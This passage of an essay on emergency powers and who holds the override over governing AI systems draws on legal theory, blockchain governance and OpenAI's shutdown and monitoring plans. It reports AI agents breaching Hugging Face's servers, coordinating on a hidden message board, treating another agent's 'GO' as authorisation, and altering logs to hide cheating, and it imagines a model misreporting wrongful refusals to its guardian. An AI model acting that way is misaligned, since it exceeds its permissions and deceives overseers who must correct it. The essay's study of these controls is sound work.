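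Emergency rule can also substitute for legislation. Congress several times let its export control statute expire, and presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring emergencies. From August 2001 until the Act of 2018, the regulations that Lutnick later used against Anthropic depended on one of these declarations. In November 2026, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urged Congress to begin limiting the executive's powers.

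If the guardian of a benefits model could renew a halt by publishing a notice, the sunset clause would require little more than a yearly explanation. That explanation would have some value because journalists and courts could examine it, but the guardian could keep the halt in place for decades by repeating that conditions had not yet normalised.

### Breaking the law openly

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual answers to a crisis into two camps. Legalists write emergency powers into the law and constrain them, while extralegalists hold that a serious crisis requires action outside the law. Gross defended a version of the extralegal view in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2003. He argued that an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must then publicly disclose what happened and why. The public, usually acting through its representatives,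 decides whether to approve. A legislature can pass an act of indemnity, a prosecutor can decline to bring charges, a jury can acquit, or voters can re-elect the official. If the public does not approve, the official faces punishment or a claim for damages.

At the start of the Civil War in 1861, Abraham Lincoln similarly enlarged the army and navy without the approval of Congress, which was not sitting. In July he told Congress that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them, which it did in August. Lincoln had also let generals hold people without a court hearing, and Congress did not pass a law about that until March 1863, which shows that ratification can come much too late for the people affected.

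Gross would keep such acts illegal because he thinks a power written into law tends to grow. When judges uphold an emergency measure, they create a precedent that later officials rely on in milder cases. An official who might go to prison has to be very sure of the danger before acting. Ackerman agrees that emergency measures are at grave risk of becoming normal, but thinks legislatures can reduce that risk by taking over some of the judges' role in controlling them.

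Gross's proposal suits the case of the poisoned reservoir well. Parliament could leave the water charter covering only households without water, instead of extending it to "any comparable harm". The guardian would then halt the model illegally, publish the pesticide readings the same day and ask parliament to approve the halt.

For this to work, the system would have to record who gave the order and who carried it out. Parliament would also need a deadline, perhaps thirty days, with silence counting as refusal. Otherwise a guardian with friends in parliament could escape punishment without ever winning approval. Another difficulty is that a junior engineer who entered the command would be risking prison on the guardian's judgement.

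Gross's safeguard depends on a public willing to punish. A majority that was frightened or that benefited might approve almost anything done to a minority, and a city's relieved water users would probably forgive the guardian for ruining the upland farmers. The opposite mistake is also likely. A cautious official may leave a dangerous model running because halting it illegally could end their career, and they would not be jailed for obeying the charter.

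Lutnick's letter did not follow this procedure. The Commerce Department insisted that it had the authority and did not ask Congress to ratify the order. Under Gross's proposal, officials would have had to admit that the order might be illegal, publish their evidence and wait for a verdict.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, tested whether states of emergency were associated with democratic decline in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that draws on the assessments of more than 3,000 country experts. The data contained 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases with records of declared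 emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

Lührmann and Rooney first found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75%. This increase is relative, so if four in a hundred democracies would otherwise have declined over some period, seven in a hundred would do so under an emergency. The finding is therefore consistent with most emergencies ending without any decline. When a serious decline did coincide with an emergency, however, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

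The correlation has several possible explanations. Emergency powers may help a leader weaken courts and opponents. A leader who already intends to weaken them may declare an emergency as a convenient first step, in which case a stricter emergency clause might only have changed the method. Alternatively, a war or attempted coup may cause both the emergency and the decline. The comparison with a fever fits more than one of these explanations, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

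Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made crises but not with those declared over natural disasters. This is evidence against the idea that every declaration damages democracy, but it doesn't show whether leaders exploit political crises or the crises themselves do the damage. Peltz also found less abuse where courts, opposition oversight and constitutional design constrained the executive.

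In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Countries whose constitutions had no emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries whose constitutions had them. Leaving emergency provisions out of a charter is therefore not obviously the safe choice, which is some evidence against Gross.

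They also scored each constitution on two scales. One measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and what grounds the constitution allows. The other measures what powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. In their earlier data, governments declared more emergencies where declaring was easier. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that human rights also suffered more after natural disasters in countries where declaring was easier. Disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments used the disasters as a pretext, though weak states may both suffer more deaths and write constitutions that grant more emergency powers.

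In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, a study of 79 countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found a similar pattern with terrorism. Emergencies brought more repression, and countries under them were more likely to suffer further attacks. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected declarations to be unpopular with voters.

The pandemic made comparison easier because nearly every country faced the same threat within a few weeks. Ninety-nine governments had declared an emergency over it by 10 May 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt tracked declarations day by day in up to 158 countries. Governments that stood to gain more power by declaring an emergency were much more likely to do so. The difficulty of declaring one made no clear difference this time.

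Their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant" goes too far. In their own estimates, governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. They also warn that governments misused the pandemic against journalists, but countries under a state of emergency were no more likely than others to arrest or obstruct journalists. There was a clear difference only among autocracies, where 52% of those with large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with small ones.

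*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) counted 101 declarations of emergency among 180 states by 12 June 2020. It found that governments tended to copy their neighbours, and that a country's type of government explained its decision better than its preparation for a pandemic did. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argued that legislatures, courts and local governments had restrained national leaders quite effectively. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that the many lawsuits also show how often leaders overstepped. According to Calcea (2021), V-Dem's monitoring found worrying violations of democratic standards in two out of three countries, including nearly half of the democracies.

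Like South Africa, which used an ordinary statute, other democracies responded to the pandemic without declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 79% of democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree declared a pandemic emergency. Where leaders had more of that power, the share was between 41% and 60%. India imposed a strict national lockdown without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute found that leaders in five declining democracies had used powers that worked like emergency powers but were called something else.

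Strict rules can also lead to open breaches. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because an extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break, though a court can at least identify the breach.

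None of these studies concerned AI, and countries do not receive their constitutions at random. A society that trusts its government may choose a different emergency clause and also have fewer abuses. Still, the pandemic results suggest that parliament should consider what the holder of an override stands to gain, as well as how many people must approve its use. A guardian who needs three signatures but can then appoint the clerks and choose the next model has more reason to declare an emergency than one who can act alone but gains nothing from it.

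### After the order lapses

When an order suspending freedom of assembly expires, people can meet again the next day, because the right stayed in the constitution and nobody has to rebuild it. But expiry doesn't reverse every emergency measure. The Turkish government dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs during the emergency that followed a failed coup in 2016, and they did not automatically get those jobs back when the emergency ended two years later.

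A halted model is similar, because engineers can restart it, but a replacement model goes on deciding claims until somebody removes it. If an emergency order gave the guardian six months to replace the benefits model, the guardian would lose that power after six months, but the guardian's model would stay in charge. Similarly, the constitution Sulla had written stayed in force after he resigned.

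By then the old model may be hard to bring back, even if a copy survives, because the agency may have adapted its software and staff to the new version. People who want to keep the replacement could argue, perhaps correctly, that a second change would put claimants at risk. That argument would get stronger the longer the emergency lasted, even if the replacement had been unnecessary.

Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that legislation passed under an emergency should lapse when the emergency ends, unless parliament passes it again in the normal way. A charter could treat a replacement model the same way. A court or an archive would keep a copy of the old weights. The agency would also run the old version on current claims, without acting on its answers, so that engineers could keep it up to date. When the emergency order expired, the replacement would lose its authority unless parliament approved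 it after public tests.

Parliament would still have to decide what would happen if it rejected the replacement. Returning automatically to the old model would bring back the fault if nobody had repaired it. Giving the work back to the clerks would be safer, provided the agency still employed enough of them.

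## Automatic triggers and shared keys

Time limits and votes in parliament restrain a guardian who has already declared an emergency. Engineers can instead try to avoid relying on one person's judgement, either by programming a system to halt a model whenever a measurement crosses a threshold or by building a switch that works only if several people agree to use it. OpenAI is developing automatic shutdowns for its own research, and some blockchain networks have given emergency powers to councils whose members must act together.

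### OpenAI's automatic shutdown

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already had monitoring software that could have raised the alarm, but it was not running the software on the tests where the breach began. The software uses one AI model to read another's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and look for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. On 26 August, OpenAI published a plan for faster shutdowns in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A week later, it described the same work in a letter to two Democratic members of the House, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026).

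Under the plan, people still decide for now whether to pause an activity. The monitors page researchers and security engineers about the most serious alerts at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within thirty minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI says it is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page. It eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

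By November the company had built part of this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work its research models are doing and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor that finds a problem can raise an alert or pause the task directly, depending on the risk. It sends the task's number to Control Room, which refuses the task's next request for output. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly reuse permissions they have already checked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trains its models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

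The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, but in the summer the slow part was noticing the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, and six days later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

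### Who sets the threshold, and who can change it

A rule such as "stop if the model reaches the internet" can be applied almost automatically, but "stop if the issue is severe" requires somebody to define severity. OpenAI is writing its own list of the behaviours that require escalation and the response to each. It also decides who may pause a test, who may end it and who may approve a restart. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's management, and the safety committee of the foundation's board oversees the arrangement. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the research group METR, had begun to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. If they conclude that a threshold is too high, it would still be up to the company to lower it.

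OpenAI has some reason to limit its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. Each false alarm can also stop an experiment.

Mistaken shutdowns would do far more harm at a benefits agency. Suppose an automatic trigger halts the agency's model by mistake on one day in a thousand. The chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. After the second one, with claimants queuing outside, the minister will want a higher threshold. Whoever raises it may be deciding that the next real fault won't trigger a shutdown, although nobody will call this an emergency decision. Staff can also switch a trigger off, as junior employees of the London Metal Exchange did with the automatic price bands on the morning of the nickel crisis.

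An automatic trigger therefore moves the decision to an earlier date. This is an advantage because parliament can debate a threshold in public before anyone knows whose claims or crops the next emergency will affect. It also prevents a guardian from using the decision to help the uplands on the night of the emergency.

An automatic trigger, however, responds only to the number it measures. In the river basin, a trigger based on the count of households without water would still miss the poisoned reservoir. It would also halt the model after an earthquake, and no guardian could refuse the shutdown. Parliament would probably keep a manual switch for the cases the trigger misses, and would then have to decide who should hold it.

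The designers must also choose what happens if the trigger breaks. OpenAI built Control Room to refuse all requests if it fails or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where a stoppage mostly causes delay. In a ministry, the same design would let anyone who could damage the trigger halt the government's work. But if the model kept running when the trigger failed, anyone who wanted to keep a faulty model in place could disable the trigger first.

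A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would build the cautious default into the hardware. As Axios describes it, chips would run only with a valid licence. If licences expired every month, the office that issued them could halt a governing model by not renewing them, and a court that can review only orders might be unable to intervene.

### Who supplies the readings

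At OpenAI, other AI systems produce most of the readings. Classifiers monitor a model's internal state and send anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the staff. Such monitors miss a lot. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on forty simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time.

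A model may also interfere with the readings that an automatic trigger relies on. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors received, but a trigger that depends on a model's own account of its work still needs protection from that model.

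A human holder who relies on such readings has a similar problem. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that a ruler can keep the right to decide while the real power passes to whoever controls the ruler's information. Niu takes this pattern from imperial China, where the Tang emperors began using palace eunuchs as messengers after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports before the emperor first and to delay others. They gained real power this way without taking the throne, and sometimes without forging any documents.

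Niu also tells the story of the Qin minister Zhao Gao, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Zhao later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that few people would tell the emperor anything Zhao disliked. Niu compares this with training a model on human approval, which can teach it to agree with its users even when they are wrong.

Suppose the benefits model writes its guardian a weekly summary. The model has wrongly refused 9,000 people in the past year, but the summaries list them as ineligible and report that decisions are getting faster. The guardian reads each summary, sees no emergency and signs it. The guardian still has the legal power to halt the model but knows of no reason to use it. In Schmitt's terms, the guardian decides only in form whether there is an emergency, because the decision follows from an account the guardian cannot check.

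As statistical evidence for the trap, Niu also reports that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such governments absorb failures internally, so the public never hears of them. But the figures would look the same if capable governments actually had fewer failures, so they cannot show that the trap exists.

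The palace comparison also overstates how helpless the guardian is. An emperor could not visit every province, but 9,000 people know that they have lost their benefits, and some will complain to a newspaper or sue. Niu recommends adding checks that slow approval and leave a record. The agency could have clerks decide 200 randomly chosen claims by hand each month and send the results straight to the guardian. If the model wrongly refuses 9,000 of the 480,000 claims it receives in a year, each sample will contain about four of those refusals. The guardian should be able to see a pattern within a few months.

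The July events also show the value of information from outside the company. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and OpenAI did not connect the alert to the intrusion until 20 July. Congress has had less independent information. Constantin notes that OpenAI's letter to the two House Democrats did not include the breach logs, so they had to rely on the company's description.

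### Nine keyholders

A shared *m*-of-*n* switch needs the approval of at least *m* of its *n* keyholders. Any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block it by refusing, because only *m* − 1 remain. For example, it takes five people to block a five-of-nine switch but only three to block a seven-of-nine switch.

The simplest shared-key system is a program that counts approvals. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published another method, which divides a secret code among the keyholders. For a switch that needs two people, the code can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each keyholder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the code, but a single point is compatible with every possible code. A switch that needs three or more people can use a curve instead of a line.

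Shared keys are better for controlling who can restart a model than who can stop it. Engineers can encrypt the model's weights so that nobody can load them without enough keys, but anyone who can cut the power to the building can stop the model without a key.

Suppose nine keyholders vote independently on whether to halt the benefits model. Each votes to halt with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.05 in a false alarm. The chance that exactly *k* of them vote to halt is C(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, where *p* is 0.9 or 0.05 and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Adding the chances for every *k* that reaches the required number gives these results:

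| Votes needed | Refusals that block a halt | Real emergencies halted | False alarms halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 | Almost 100% | 37% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 99.9% | 0.003% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 94.7% | 0.000003% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 38.7% | Almost 0% |

A single guardian with the same judgement would halt 90% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms. The five-of-nine switch does much better on both counts, because five people must make the same mistake to produce a wrong result. Requiring seven votes makes the group about sixty times as likely to miss a real emergency, and the false halts it prevents were already extremely rare. It also lets a supplier keep a faulty model in use by winning over only three keyholders.

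These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. Suppose the prime minister appoints five of the nine, and all five vote as the prime minister wishes. The prime minister can then halt the model alone, and can also prevent a halt, since five refusals block it. If the prime minister's judgement is as good as any other keyholder's, the model is halted in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms, the same as with a single key. False halts become about 1,500 times as likely, even though the written rule is the same. Under a seven-of-nine rule, the prime minister would need two more votes to halt the model but could still block a halt.

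Keyholders can also lose their independence by relying on the same source. Suppose each misses one emergency in ten because the agency's report omits it. If all nine read the same report, they miss the same emergencies, and the switch stops 90% of emergencies whether it requires one vote or nine. Rost (2026) argues similarly in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that under a hypothetical superintelligent authority, checks that are normally separate would start to fail together, because each depends on people's ability to understand what the system is doing.

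A charter can reduce both problems by letting different bodies appoint the keyholders and by giving the keyholders different sources of information. A judge, a doctors' association, a claimants' group and the opposition could each name some of the nine, and some keyholders could rely on the clerks' samples. The nine would probably disagree more often, which is useful as long as five can still agree in an emergency.

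A state could give some of the keys to AI models, which can vote within seconds, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and may defer to one another. During the July breach, an OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation.

### The DAO

In 2016 thousands of people put money into The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund that was supposed to need no guardian. The fund was a program on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers store and check. Programs on Ethereum can move its currency, ether, automatically. Investors were to vote on projects, and the program would pay out the money without managers. By the end of May they had put in about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million.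 The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June somebody took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, from The DAO. Its program let investors withdraw their share, but it sent the money before it reduced their balance. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, and The DAO kept paying because its records still showed the full balance. The code held the withdrawn ether in a separate fund for several weeks before anyone could spend it, which left time to respond.

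An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code had allowed it. Nobody established who wrote the letter, but the argument was awkward for people who had promised that the code would govern. Developers first proposed that the operators of the network's computers refuse to process transactions from the fund. They dropped the idea in late June after researchers found that it would expose the network to a new attack. The alternative was a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that would move the money to a program from which investors could reclaim it.

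Developers took guidance from an informal vote in which each ether counted as one vote. About 87% of the votes supported the fork, but only around 5.5% of all ether was used to vote. The developers of the main Ethereum software then made the fork its default setting. On 20 July most operators adopted the new rules, and investors could get their ether back. A minority refused and continued the old record, in which the attacker kept the money. That network became Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both networks.

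*Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman, Mannan and colleagues, 2018) interprets the DAO affair through Kelsen and Schmitt. It compares government by code with Kelsen's legal order, in which rules get their validity only from other rules. Schmitt saw that order as a machine that runs itself. The DAO's code could not deal adequately with the theft, so people had to settle the matter outside it. The article also takes up Schmitt's argument that private interests can combine to exploit such an order, and treats this as an inherent weakness of networks governed only by their code.

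The fork supports much of this reading. The code did not specify whether 5.5% was a sufficient turnout or who should choose the default setting, and some supporters of the fork had their own money in The DAO. It is harder to identify a sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because the developers could publish new software but could not make anyone run it, and those who disagreed kept a working network of their own. A state cannot split in this way. The upland farmers and the city cannot each run their preferred water model on the same reservoir, so one side would have to prevail.

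### An emergency council

Some blockchain networks have since decided in advance who may act in an emergency. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve members, elected by its token holders. Any nine of them can change the network's software immediately, so any four can block an emergency change.

In April 2026 hackers stole about $290 million from KelpDAO, a service that pays returns on people's ether, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Within days the council transferred about 30,000 ether, worth roughly $70 million, from the thieves' address to one where it would stay frozen until Arbitrum's governing process decided what to do with it. By contrast, the response to the DAO theft had taken nearly five weeks and split the network.

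This looks more like Schmitt's commissarial dictator than his sovereign. The council held a commission from the token holders, used it for one purpose and left them to decide what to do with the money. But its power went well beyond a halt. It moved ether out of an account whose key it did not have, and nine members could do the same to an honest user. That user would have to rely on publicity, the council's restraint and the next election. Votes are weighted by token holdings, so a few large holders could fill several seats and recreate the problem of the five appointees.

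A benefits agency could copy the council's division of labour by letting keyholders halt the model and leaving parliament to decide what happens next. A delay does little harm to frozen ether, though its price may fall, but the agency's queue would grow by 32,000 claims for every month that parliament took to decide.

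## Whether someone must have the last word

Leaving parliament to decide what follows a halt may only move the problem. If parliament can overrule the keyholders, it seems to hold the real power over the model. But if a court can strike down parliament's decision, the court seems to hold that power instead. According to an argument much older than Schmitt's, such a chain must end with a person or body whom nobody can overrule, and whose power is therefore unlimited.

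### Hobbes's regress

The best-known version of this argument is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). A legal limit on the sovereign is worth little unless somebody can judge whether the sovereign has broken it and punish the breach. But anyone with that power stands above the sovereign, and so is the true sovereign. If the law limits this judge as well, a further judge must enforce that limit, and "so continually without end". Since no state has infinitely many judges, the chain must end with someone who is free of legal limits.

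In the river basin, the guardian can halt the water model and the high court can annul the halt. Suppose a judicial council can dismiss judges who abuse the power to annul. By Hobbes's reasoning, the council has the final say over the basin's water, unless somebody can dismiss the council.

Hobbes also thought a sovereign could not limit itself, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." A parliament that passed a law against interfering with the override could repeal it a week later. He didn't think dividing the power would solve the problem either. He wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and compared a government shared between a king and two assemblies to a man with other men growing out of his sides.

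Joshua Cohen, in *Getting Past Hobbes*, explains the practical objection to dividing power. If separate bodies must agree before the state can act, the argument goes, they will sooner or later disagree. Their supporters may then take different sides, or feel loyal to none of them, and either could lead to civil war. Cohen thinks this fear moved Hobbes more than the logic of the regress did. Hobbes illustrated the danger with the Athenians, who made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis. In his telling, they would have had an enemy permanently at their gates if Solon had not pretended to be mad and proposed the war in verse.

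The fear of deadlock is reasonable, but unlimited power is dangerous too. Cohen, following Locke, argues that the risks of such power outweigh its benefits, even on assumptions that Hobbes probably shared. A guardian whom nobody can overrule can respond to pesticide in the pipes without waiting for a court, but can also cut off the uplands every summer.

### Austin and the habit of obedience

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. He defined a command as a wish backed by a threat of harm, and law as the sovereign's general commands to its subjects. The regress follows from these definitions, because a sovereign under a legal limit would be the subject of some higher sovereign. Austin called supreme power limited by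 law "a flat contradiction in terms".

Austin knew that constitutions contain rules for sovereigns, but he classed those rules as a kind of morality, which only public opinion enforces. The Acts of Union between England and Scotland, for example, required Parliament to preserve the established church of each country. Austin held that abolishing one of the churches might be immoral, or even a sin, but could not be illegal, because those who made the union could only advise later parliaments.

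Austin also conceded that when the sovereign is a body with several members, the body can bind each member by law. The king was part of the sovereign Parliament, but an act of Parliament could punish him for trying to give his own proclamation the force of a statute. A guardian who holds the override is in a weaker position than that king. As long as the guardian habitually obeys a court or parliament, Austin's theory gives no reason to call the guardian sovereign or to think that law cannot bind the office. The unlimited power would belong to some larger body. In Britain, Austin placed it in the king, the peers and the people who elected the House of Commons.

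### Hart's reply

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) contains the standard answer to Austin. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, imagined a country whose people have long obeyed a king called Rex. When Rex dies, his son Rex II issues an order. Nobody has yet acquired a habit of obeying Rex II, so on Austin's theory the order could not be called law until people had formed one. But in any working monarchy the order is law at once, because people already accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. That rule gives Rex II the right to make law, which a habit of obeying his father could not do.

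But if a rule makes Rex II a lawmaker, the same rule can limit what counts as his law. For example, it might invalidate any law that lets officials imprison people without trial. If he issues such a law anyway, he has failed to make a law, much as someone who signs a will without witnesses has usually failed to make a will. He has not disobeyed a superior, and he doesn't need to have one for the limit to apply. Hart called this kind of limit a disability, as opposed to a duty. A duty may need somebody to punish a breach, which is where the regress starts, while a disability only needs courts and officials to disregard the invalid law.

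Hart also distinguished supreme authority from unlimited authority. Rex II might be able to repeal every other law in the country but still be unable to make certain laws himself.

The river basin's charter could use a disability by providing that a halt has no legal effect after thirty days unless the high court has confirmed it. An unconfirmed order would then be void, whether or not anyone punished the guardian. But while judges can decline to apply a void law, a stopped model stays stopped until somebody restarts it. The charter would therefore also need engineers who treated the order as void, or a shared-key system that let the court restart the model without the guardian.

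Hobbes could object that the court now has unlimited power, because it decides whether a halt is valid. Hart answered that final authority need not be unlimited. A scorer's ruling in a game may be final even when it is wrong, but the scorer must still apply the scoring rule. If the scorer ignored the rule often enough, the players would be playing a different game, and they might walk off. Hart admitted that courts sometimes settle questions about the most basic rules without clear authority, and that people accept the authority only afterwards. In such cases, he wrote, "all that succeeds is success", so Schmitt could still be right about them. Cohen notes that Hart's reply is a stronger objection to Austin than to Hobbes, since a coherent legal limit might still lead to civil war.

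### A circle with nobody on top

The American philosophers Jean Hampton and Gregory Kavka, who each published a book on Hobbes in 1986, rejected the assumption that someone must have the final say on everything. A constitution can give several bodies the final say on different matters. In later work, Hampton compared democracy to two connected games. Officials play one under the constitution's rules. In the other, citizens can replace the officials and change the rules, though they too have to follow a procedure.

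*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* adds two conditions under which such a system may escape Hobbes's dilemma. Its rules must settle clearly who decides what, and the authority to make a decision must come with the power to enforce it. A court with authority over the override but no access to the machines would fail the second condition.

Suppose the guardian halts the benefits model on 1 March. On 20 March the high court finds the halt unlawful, and the engineers restart the model. In June parliament, which likes the savings, takes away the court's power to review halts, and the guardian halts the model again. In October the voters elect a different parliament, which gives the court its power back. The voters don't have the last word either, because they can vote only on election day, they cannot decide individual claims, and a court may protect claimants'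 constitutional rights against a law that most voters want.

Something like this happened in the United States after the Civil War. The army detained a Mississippi newspaper editor, William McCardle, who appealed to the Supreme Court. In March 1868, after the justices had heard his case, Congress overrode a presidential veto to repeal the law that allowed such appeals. The court accepted the repeal and dismissed the case in 1869, but it noted that prisoners still had another way to reach it, and confirmed this later that year. Nobody had the last word permanently, but prisoners had to wait until 1885 for Congress to restore the appeals.

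The circle works badly if one body is much faster than the next. In the example, the guardian can halt the model in a minute, and the court takes nineteen days to annul the halt. If the guardian waits one day after each restart and then orders another halt over some new fault, the model runs only one day in twenty, even though the guardian loses every case. Even if the court took only one day to rule, the model would run only half the time. This is another reason to require a second body's consent to repeat halts.

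An irreversible act can also break the circle. If the guardian deletes every copy of the weights, the engineers will be unable to carry out a court order to restart the AI. Parliament could do worse by cancelling the October election, because the voters would lose their means of correcting it. Each act therefore has to remain reversible until the next body has had time to respond. This is easy to arrange for the weights if the court keeps its own copy, but it is harder to protect an election from a parliament that no longer wants one.

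The bodies may also disagree about whose turn it is to decide. If the high court holds that parliament's June act was unconstitutional, the engineers have a court order to run the model and a statute that allows the guardian to keep it off. A further rule cannot settle this, just as it could not settle the dispute over the dismissed guardian, so the outcome depends on whom the engineers obey and what they expect everyone else to do.

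### Why people enforce a limit

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the American political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats these expectations as a coordination problem. He argues that limits on officials last only when the officials find it in their own interest to respect them. They will do so if enough citizens would act together against a breach, but acting together is difficult because a breach usually hurts some citizens and spares others.

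A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. The guardian unlawfully takes water worth 3 from the uplands. The uplands and the city can each resist, perhaps by refusing to pay their water bills, but whichever does so loses 1. The guardian has to return the water only if both resist.

| | City resists | City stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Uplands resist | Uplands −1, city −1 | Uplands −4, city 0 |
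| Uplands give in | Uplands −3, city −1 | Uplands −3, city 0 |

Whatever the uplands do, the city is better off staying out. The uplands can see this, so they give in, and the guardian keeps the water.

The calculation changes if the guardian may strike again. Suppose a joint victory now would end the danger, while a city that stayed out would face any later attack alone. If the city has a chance *p* of being the next victim, it loses 3*p* on average by staying out and 1 by resisting. It should resist if *p* is greater than one third, provided it expects the uplands to resist too. The guardian can make resistance less likely by giving the city a third of the stolen water. The city then gains 1 by staying out, before any later loss, so it should resist only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

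A public rule helps with the proviso. If the charter forbids only "grave public harm", the uplands and the city may disagree about whether the guardian has broken it. But if the charter voids any halt the court has not confirmed within thirty days, both know which day to act, and each knows that the other knows. Weingast applies the model to England's revolution of 1688. The Tories had tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig rivals until King James II attacked them too, and then both parties combined against him. Afterwards they agreed on a written declaration of limits on later kings.

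Officials face a similar problem when they receive an illegal order. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who chooses a policy and many officials who then choose how hard to work on it. If the ruler falls, officials who carried out an illegal policy may lose their jobs or go to prison, with worse penalties for those who did more. But the ruler is less likely to fall if most officials work hard, so each official's best choice depends on what the others do.

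Suppose an engineer gains 2 by obeying an illegal order to keep the model off, but would lose 10 if a later government punished them for it. If nearly all the engineer's colleagues obey, the chance of punishment might be 5%. The expected loss is 0.5, less than the gain of 2, so the engineer obeys too. If most colleagues stall and the guardian looks likely to lose power, the chance might be 40%. The expected loss is 4, more than the gain, so the engineer also stalls. Either pattern can sustain itself. Dragu and Polborn argue that a widely known law can move officials to the second pattern by giving each of them a reason to expect the others to refuse. A ruler who foresees this may prefer a legal policy that officials carry out well to an illegal one that they carry out badly.

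The fear of later punishment has some basis. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after the dictatorships ended.

Thousands of people can enforce the last limit on a sovereign by declining to cooperate, although none of them could rule alone. This answers Hobbes better than adding another judge above the sovereign. Austin had already noticed that the opinions of the governed restrain a sovereign, though he refused to call that restraint law. But nothing guarantees that people will refuse at the right moment, and a majority may be glad to help a ruler who harms only a minority.

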